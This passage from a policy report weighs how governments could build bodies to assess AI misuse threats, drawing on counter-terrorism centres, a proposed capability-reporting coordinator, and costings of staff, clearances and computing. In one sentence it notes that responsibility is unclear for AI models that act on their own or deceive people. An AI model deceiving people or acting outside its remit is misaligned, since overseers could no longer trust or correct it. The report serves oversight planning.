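The centres also get data differently. No statute entitles JTAC to other agencies' records, so it depends on its secondees and the goodwill of the agencies that sent them. The NCTC has a formal right of access, which helps when an agency is reluctant to share. The attempted bombing in 2009 showed the limits of that right, because the government already held the important clues but nobody had put them together. Access also raised privacy problems. Under its early rules, the NCTC had 180 days to delete other agencies'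 records about Americans if it found no link to terrorism. In 2012 the attorney general extended this to up to five years, despite objections from privacy officials.

One body should make the final judgement, but the American case shows that a law giving it that job is not enough. Particular people need to know that they are responsible for following up a doubtful report. JTAC's task was clearer because it had to choose a threat level and issue it under its own name. Other departments then decided on security measures after considering how vulnerable each site was. An AI centre could likewise judge how dangerous a new model is in the hands of likely attackers and leave ministers to decide on safeguards.

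Any such centre would also have to keep specialists working on rare threats when more common ones take up most of its time. When an MP asked in 2004 how much time JTAC spent on nuclear terrorism, the minister replied that it varied with "the number and credibility of such threats" (Hansard, 2004). That is sensible for bomb plots, which are common. But there may be no credible reports of an AI-assisted biological attack until very late, and a centre that waited for them would have no specialists ready.

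JTAC's expansion in 2008 raised the opposite worry. The extra money paid for a team that used academic research and other open sources to study why people become extremists. The Intelligence and Security Committee welcomed the research but wanted the government to consider moving the team elsewhere, so that it would not dilute JTAC's focus on immediate threats. An AI centre must judge current suspects and forecast what the next models will let them do, so it would probably need a separate team for each task, with a guaranteed share of the staff for forecasting.

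CWMD's experience suggests that governments should not start with a merger. Its staff had to work out who reported to whom while keeping old programmes running, and they had no shared product comparable to JTAC's threat level. A merger can still make sense when two offices do the same job, but the bodies that hold evidence on AI misuse do different jobs, so a government would gain more by bringing a few people from each into a small joint team.

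### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues applied the fusion-centre idea to AI in June 2024, after interviewing 66 people from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. They named the NCTC as one precedent for their coordinator. They also borrowed from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before anyone makes the flaw public.

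Their proposal covers "dual-use capabilities", which are abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also have good uses. A report would pass through these steps:

1. A "finder" notices the capability. This could be the developer, a testing company it has hired, an independent researcher or a government institute.
2. The finder reports it to one coordinating office in government, which checks what kind of danger it involves and how urgent it is.
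3. The coordinator sends it to the agency that leads on that danger, such as CISA for attacks on infrastructure.
4. That agency verifies the claim and brings in the other "defenders", which may include the developer, other AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A company discovers partway through training that its new model is far better than earlier ones at breaking into infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the same model to find weaknesses in power and water systems so that the owners can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

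Under the proposal, a worried engineer would have one coordinating office to contact, and specialists in each field would still handle the danger. The coordinator would also have to reduce the legal risks that reporting currently carries. For example, a researcher who got a model to produce nuclear secrets might break the law just by receiving them.

The finding that no agency is clearly responsible for some risks applies only partly to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues thought that agencies with experience of biological or cyber threats could fairly easily take on the AI versions. Responsibility was least clear for models that act on their own or deceive people, which are closer to misalignment. The coordinator would track such risks itself until it found a suitable agency. For biological or cyber dangers, the more likely problem is that several agencies share responsibility, as they did before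 the 2009 bombing attempt.

The coordinator would start with about 15 staff and $8 million a year, and would handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week. That seems manageable, because most reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. These resources would not be enough to review reports about suspicious users, since OpenAI alone sends the police about two a day.

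O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious agency to host the office. They considered two parts of the Commerce Department: its export control bureau, which already received some reports on AI capabilities, and its testing institute. CISA had experience sharing warnings with companies, and the Energy Department had laboratories and weapons experts. They wanted an office that was impartial, secure, technically skilled and trusted by companies. After the upheavals of 2025 and 2026, it would be hard to argue that the testing institute was still stable enough to host it.

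The proposal also asked Congress for stronger reporting duties. At the time, Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report some test results, but that requirement rested on a law that governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the requirement. The clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 created in 2026 does a small part of the coordinator's job, but it was not designed to receive reports that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

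### Where the comparison with terrorism fails

When Britain set up JTAC, public bodies held nearly all the evidence it needed, and ministers could tell them to cooperate. Private companies such as OpenAI hold much of the best evidence about AI, and ministers can't second their safety staff to MI5. A right of access like the NCTC's would not solve this problem, because it covers only government agencies.

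O'Brien and colleagues also mention a better precedent, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which is part of the US Treasury. It collects the reports that banks must file about suspicious transactions, and the law protects banks from being sued for filing them. AI developers could have a similar duty and similar protection. The drawback is that banks file more than four million of these reports a year, partly because they risk punishment for missing something and lose little by reporting too much. A duty on AI companies would need a narrow definition of what to report.

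Wasil and colleagues, who also draw on counter-terrorism, suggest placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. An auditor could see a worrying test result before the company decided whether to report it. However, few officials have the skill to recognise such a result, and auditors who spend years at a company may come to share its outlook.

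Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about terrorist groups. In 2004 and 2005 JTAC reviewed Britain's national threat level every quarter, which was often enough for groups that took months to recruit, train and plan. By late 2026, the British AI institute estimated that open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. Waiting for a quarterly review could use up about half of that time before anyone acted. For the same reason, the year that defenders had in O'Brien's example now looks optimistic.

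Capability can also spread more suddenly with AI. A terrorist group usually has to learn bomb-making for itself, so agencies can look for training camps, purchases and failed attempts. A new model can make thousands of people more capable on the day of its release, including some whom no agency has heard of. JTAC's old definitions based the threat level on "available intelligence and recent events", and the release would change neither that day. An AI centre would have to revise its judgement because of a test result, even if its intelligence partners had nothing new to report.

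Terrorism analysts also get regular chances to learn from their mistakes. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 changed how JTAC and its customers thought about transport, and the London bombings forced the agencies to reconsider how quickly a person could become an extremist. Nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic attack with AI, so an AI centre could be badly wrong for years without finding out. Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent AI emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and warn national security advisers, along with regular drills and agreed triggers for emergency plans. Drills can help a little, for example by revealing that nobody knows whom to call, but they cannot show whether the centre's estimate of the threat was right.

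The approach used for terrorism still suits evidence about who intends harm, which comes from the same agencies whether the weapon is a bomb or a virus. For evidence about AI models, the centre would need standing agreements with developers and the testing institute, and a rule requiring a new assessment for each major release. It should also put an expiry date on every judgement about what AI makes possible, so that officials do not rely on one based on last year's models.

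## What money, staff and time a new body needs

The counterterrorism centres opened within months because other agencies lent them analysts who already held clearances. A new body for AI has to buy or hire much more of what it needs, and existing bodies show roughly what that costs. The ages below run to December 2026, and a dash marks a figure the government keeps secret or does not clearly report.

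| Body | Money | Staff | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | 3 years |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Less than a third of AISI's | 3 years |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for testing contracts | 145, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | 4 months with enforcement powers |
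| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | — | 2 years |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million in total | — | 1 year |
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | — | — | Less than 1 year |
| Britain's terrorism centre (JTAC) | — | Lent by 16 departments and agencies | 23 years |
| US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | — | More than 1,000, including contractors | 22 years |
| US Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) | A little over $400 million a year | Fewer than 300 federal employees | 9 years |

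AISI is a better guide to the cost of a new body than the NCTC or CWMD, whose work is much broader. AISI spends at most £660,000 a year for each technical employee, including what it spends on policy staff, operations and grants.

The American centre has much less money than AISI, but reports differ on how much less. The Associated Press puts its budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. A loan probably explains the difference. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the centre received $10 million from a government technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which raised its working budget to about $15 million a year. The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but in November 2026 the Associated Press still gave the allocation as $10 million.

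### Pay

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated the resources the Commerce centre would need for all the work the administration had given it. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for each post, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and running costs bring the total to about $350,000 a year per post. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people for a year and leave nothing for computing.

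Industry pays much more than government. In 2025, leading AI developers often advertised research engineering posts at salaries above $300,000, plus company shares. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service.

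The pay gap makes hiring harder, but not impossible. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff while paying at most £145,000 for non-senior posts, probably because the work is interesting and the institute has a good reputation. A lack of vacancies and citizenship rules can also limit hiring. In December 2025 NIST was looking for experts to join the Commerce centre as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. By 30 September 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The centre also employs only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

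### Waiting for clearances

Staff who need to see secret intelligence or weapons data must wait for a clearance. ClearanceJobs, an American recruitment site, reports official average waiting times for defence industry applicants from April to June 2026. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the process, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for the decision.

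The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter, 60 days for the investigation for Top Secret and similar posts, but it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and includes applicants from outside industry. If both figures described the same people, the slowest tenth would have waited about 430 days for the investigation alone, since 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. AI researchers who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives may well be among the slowest tenth.

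Planners should treat all these numbers with caution. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruitment blog post, reports that a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review in December 2025 found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, with a third of it wrong by more than 20%. GAO also found that the statistics leave out some time at the start of the process. Published averages can also change. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the council first gave 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter and later gave 92 for the same quarter.

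Britain publishes targets for clearance times instead of averages. In 2022, the target for Developed Vetting, the highest common level of clearance, was to complete 85% of cases within 95 days. The target for the level below was 25 days, according to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The vetting service can fall far short when demand rises. It completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time in April 2022 and 54% that November, according to the office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

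Ministers told an MP that the vetting service had met its targets since April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). When another MP asked for the average times, the minister, Dan Jarvis, did not give them, but said that officials regularly review the targets (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). The targets for 2026 may therefore differ from the older ones. A new British body could reasonably plan for about three months per Developed Vetting case, with some taking longer.

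The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through US government vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before full vetting is finished, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The estimate covers many kinds of government job, including some with no access to secrets. A new AI tester could begin with open-weight models and published biology, but might not see intelligence about attackers until months later.

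### Premises, computing and access to models

A testing body can do much of its work through a developer's own service, so it needs little hardware for that work. It needs its own secure computers to examine a model's weights or ask classified questions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests 128 to 512 advanced AI processors for this, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

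At an illustrative $40,000 each, those processors would cost between $5 million and $20 million. The Federation estimates that its proposed centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, so the processors would account for only a small part of the total. Security probably accounts for much more. The Federation wants the site to have no connection to outside networks and to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. It cites research that found no existing data centre or AI company secure enough, so some of the protection still has to be invented.

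Construction would begin 12 to 18 months after the start of the plan. Until then, the centre could use the Energy Department's classified computers, which would save time, but those computers have other users. The Federation warns that without a secure site, hosting a model would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, and the centre's tests would be much more limited.

Contractors are quicker to hire. The Institute for Progress sets aside 10% of the cost of staff and overheads for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. Those amounts might cover cyber tests, but they would not pay for many laboratory trials. In October 2026 Britain announced £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the extra £120 million for AISI in the same package, although the initiative will also work on detecting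 and tracking biological threats.

Money does not guarantee access to a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Developers may also limit how many questions testers can send, or change the model during testing and make the earlier results unreliable. A larger team can do more in a short time, but only if its members are ready when access begins.

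### A worked example

Suppose that a new body hires 30 people a year and loses 25% of its staff each year. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Its size after t years is:

staff = 120 × (1 − e^(−0.25t))

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The body stops growing at 120 because 25% of 120 is 30, so as many people leave each year as join. If recruits cannot start until they have a clearance, and each waits nine months, the whole curve moves nine months later:

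| Years since hiring began | Staff with no wait | Staff with a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 2 | 47 | 32 |
| 3 | 63 | 52 |
| 5 | 86 | 79 |

The wait for clearances reduces staff numbers most in the early years. After one year, the body has almost three-quarters fewer staff than it would without the wait, but after five years the gap is less than a tenth. The calculation also assumes that nobody takes another job while waiting. If recruits can start on unclassified work at once, the body has 47 people after two years, but only about 27 of them have been there long enough to hold a clearance.

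Keeping staff matters more as time passes. If only 15% left each year, the body would have 52 people after two years instead of 47, but it would eventually reach 200 instead of 120. A government in a hurry should therefore spend first on recruitment and faster vetting, and then on pay rises to keep staff.

The yearly cost of a body with 47 staff can be estimated from the Institute for Progress's rates, plus an assumed sum for secure premises:

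| Item | How calculated | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 47 × $350,000 | $16.5 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff cost | $1.6 million |
| Contractors | 10% of staff and overheads | $1.8 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff and overheads | $1.4 million |
| Secure premises | Assumed rent, guards and upkeep | $3.0 million |
| Total | | About $24 million |

This is about $520,000 per person. If the body paid 50% more for its staff, the total would rise to about $35 million, still less than half of AISI's budget. The example leaves out the cost of laboratory trials and of building a site that could hold a developer's model weights.

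### How large the body should be

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of two versions of the Commerce centre. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests for weapons and cyber risks, but could do little to guide what intelligence agencies collect. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million.

The larger figure, $84 million, relies on the Institute's expectation that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, which would free the staff who built it for other work. That expectation is doubtful, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range at the first attempt. If other tests become outdated as quickly, the figure may be too low.

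The Federation of American Scientists has a larger plan, which would give an enlarged Commerce centre 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, on top of the set-up cost. The centre would test models, and its director would also become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could add threat assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing. The annual budget works out at roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, close to AISI's figure and well above that in the worked example.

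The Federation wanted to recruit the technical staff within 18 months. At 30 hires a year and 25% annual attrition, the centre would take more than four years to reach 80 staff and would never reach 150. To meet the deadline, it would have to hire 64 people a year for a staff of 80, or 120 a year for a staff of 150, even if clearances caused no delay. The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027, but in late 2026 the real centre still had no permanent director.

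A bill that the US House science committee approved in June 2026 would give the centre $20 million a year, less than the worked example costs. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

Other dangerous industries offer another way to estimate the number of staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, counted the government employees who audit companies in several American industries. They then scaled each number to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion:

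| Industry | Government audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large country would need hundreds of people if the risks of AI stay high and a few companies continue to dominate. They call their estimates rough. The nuclear estimate is especially uncertain because it multiplies a team of 40 by between 31 and 50, and using 50 instead of 31 adds hundreds of people. The method also ties staff to revenue, so if the AI industry's sales doubled, the estimated number of testers would double even if the same companies released the same number of models.

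An estimate based on the testing work itself is similar. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests need up to a dozen people per threat, so testing one model for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats could take 48 people. If five developers submitted models in the same few weeks, the body could need 240. 48 might be enough if the models came one at a time, so developers could save the government a lot of money by agreeing to spread out their requests.

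### Faster ways to find people

Secondment saves the most time, because the person already has a clearance. According to the Performance Accountability Council, Defense Department offices took up to two days in the spring of 2026 to accept the clearance of someone moving within the department. A new Top Secret clearance took eight months. Secondment can also save money, since the home agency sometimes keeps paying the salary. But few officials know how to test advanced models, and the Institute for Progress thinks staff loans could not support even its limited centre.

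Term appointments bring in outsiders for a fixed period. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in 2025, places technologists in federal agencies this way. Horizon reports that Executive Order 14409 directed the office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force. Term appointments may attract people who would never leave industry permanently, which is the idea behind Kratsios's "tours of duty".

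The drawback of short terms is turnover. A body that hires 30 people a year for two years each can never have more than 60 staff, half the limit in the worked example. Someone on a two-year term who waits nine months for a security clearance has only 15 months left to use it. Short terms therefore suit unclassified testing, but staff who handle secret intelligence should serve at least four years.

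NSPM-11 directs the Office of Personnel Management to set up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside specialists whom the government vets in advance and can call on when needed. This could be very useful after an alarming test result, when officials need a virologist or a network specialist within days, without waiting for them to be vetted. The reserve is less suited to routine testing, since its members have other jobs. Many of the best would probably come from AI companies, which would need them during the same emergency and might have an interest in the result.

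Outside organisations can help too. Horizon has launched a fellowship to place experienced technical and policy staff in federal offices quickly. Stein and colleagues suggest that testing bodies keep a list of accredited experts and agree terms with them in advance, so that appointing one takes little paperwork. The national AI laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed would save no time at first, because it would itself have to be set up.

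A sensible mix would use seconded intelligence analysts from the first day, fixed-term staff for most of the testing, and a reserve of experts in rare specialities. The body would still need a permanent core of staff who remember why earlier tests failed and know which of a developer's engineers to call.

### Building while the models improve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to several estimates from 2026, this length doubles about every four months, a 64-fold increase over two years. If a model can manage 16-hour tasks when a government announces a new body, its successors would manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of work, by the time the body has its 47 staff two years later.

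Even the shorter delays are long by this measure. Task length would double twice while a recruit waited for a Top Secret clearance, and more than four times during the Federation's 18-month building plan. The Federation also wants the Government Accountability Office to review the centre's size after three years, by which time task length would have doubled nine times.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem in some ways. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a 64-fold increase in their length does not make a biological attack 64 times as likely. The trend may also slow down. Much of what a new body learns stays useful long after individual test results go out of date, because its staff get better at designing tests and its records of older models show how fast a danger is growing.

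With enough money, a government can rent ordinary computing and commission written tests within weeks or months. It can test any open-weight model immediately. Hiring cleared specialists, setting up a highly secure site and earning a developer's trust take much longer, and extra money shortens the wait only a little. A new body should therefore start the slow work first, submitting clearance applications and asking developers for access before it has chosen its offices.

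A new body must also keep hiring, because staff can leave faster than new ones arrive. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. Even at ordinary attrition, the body in the worked example would shrink from 47 people to about 37 after one year and 29 after two if it stopped recruiting.
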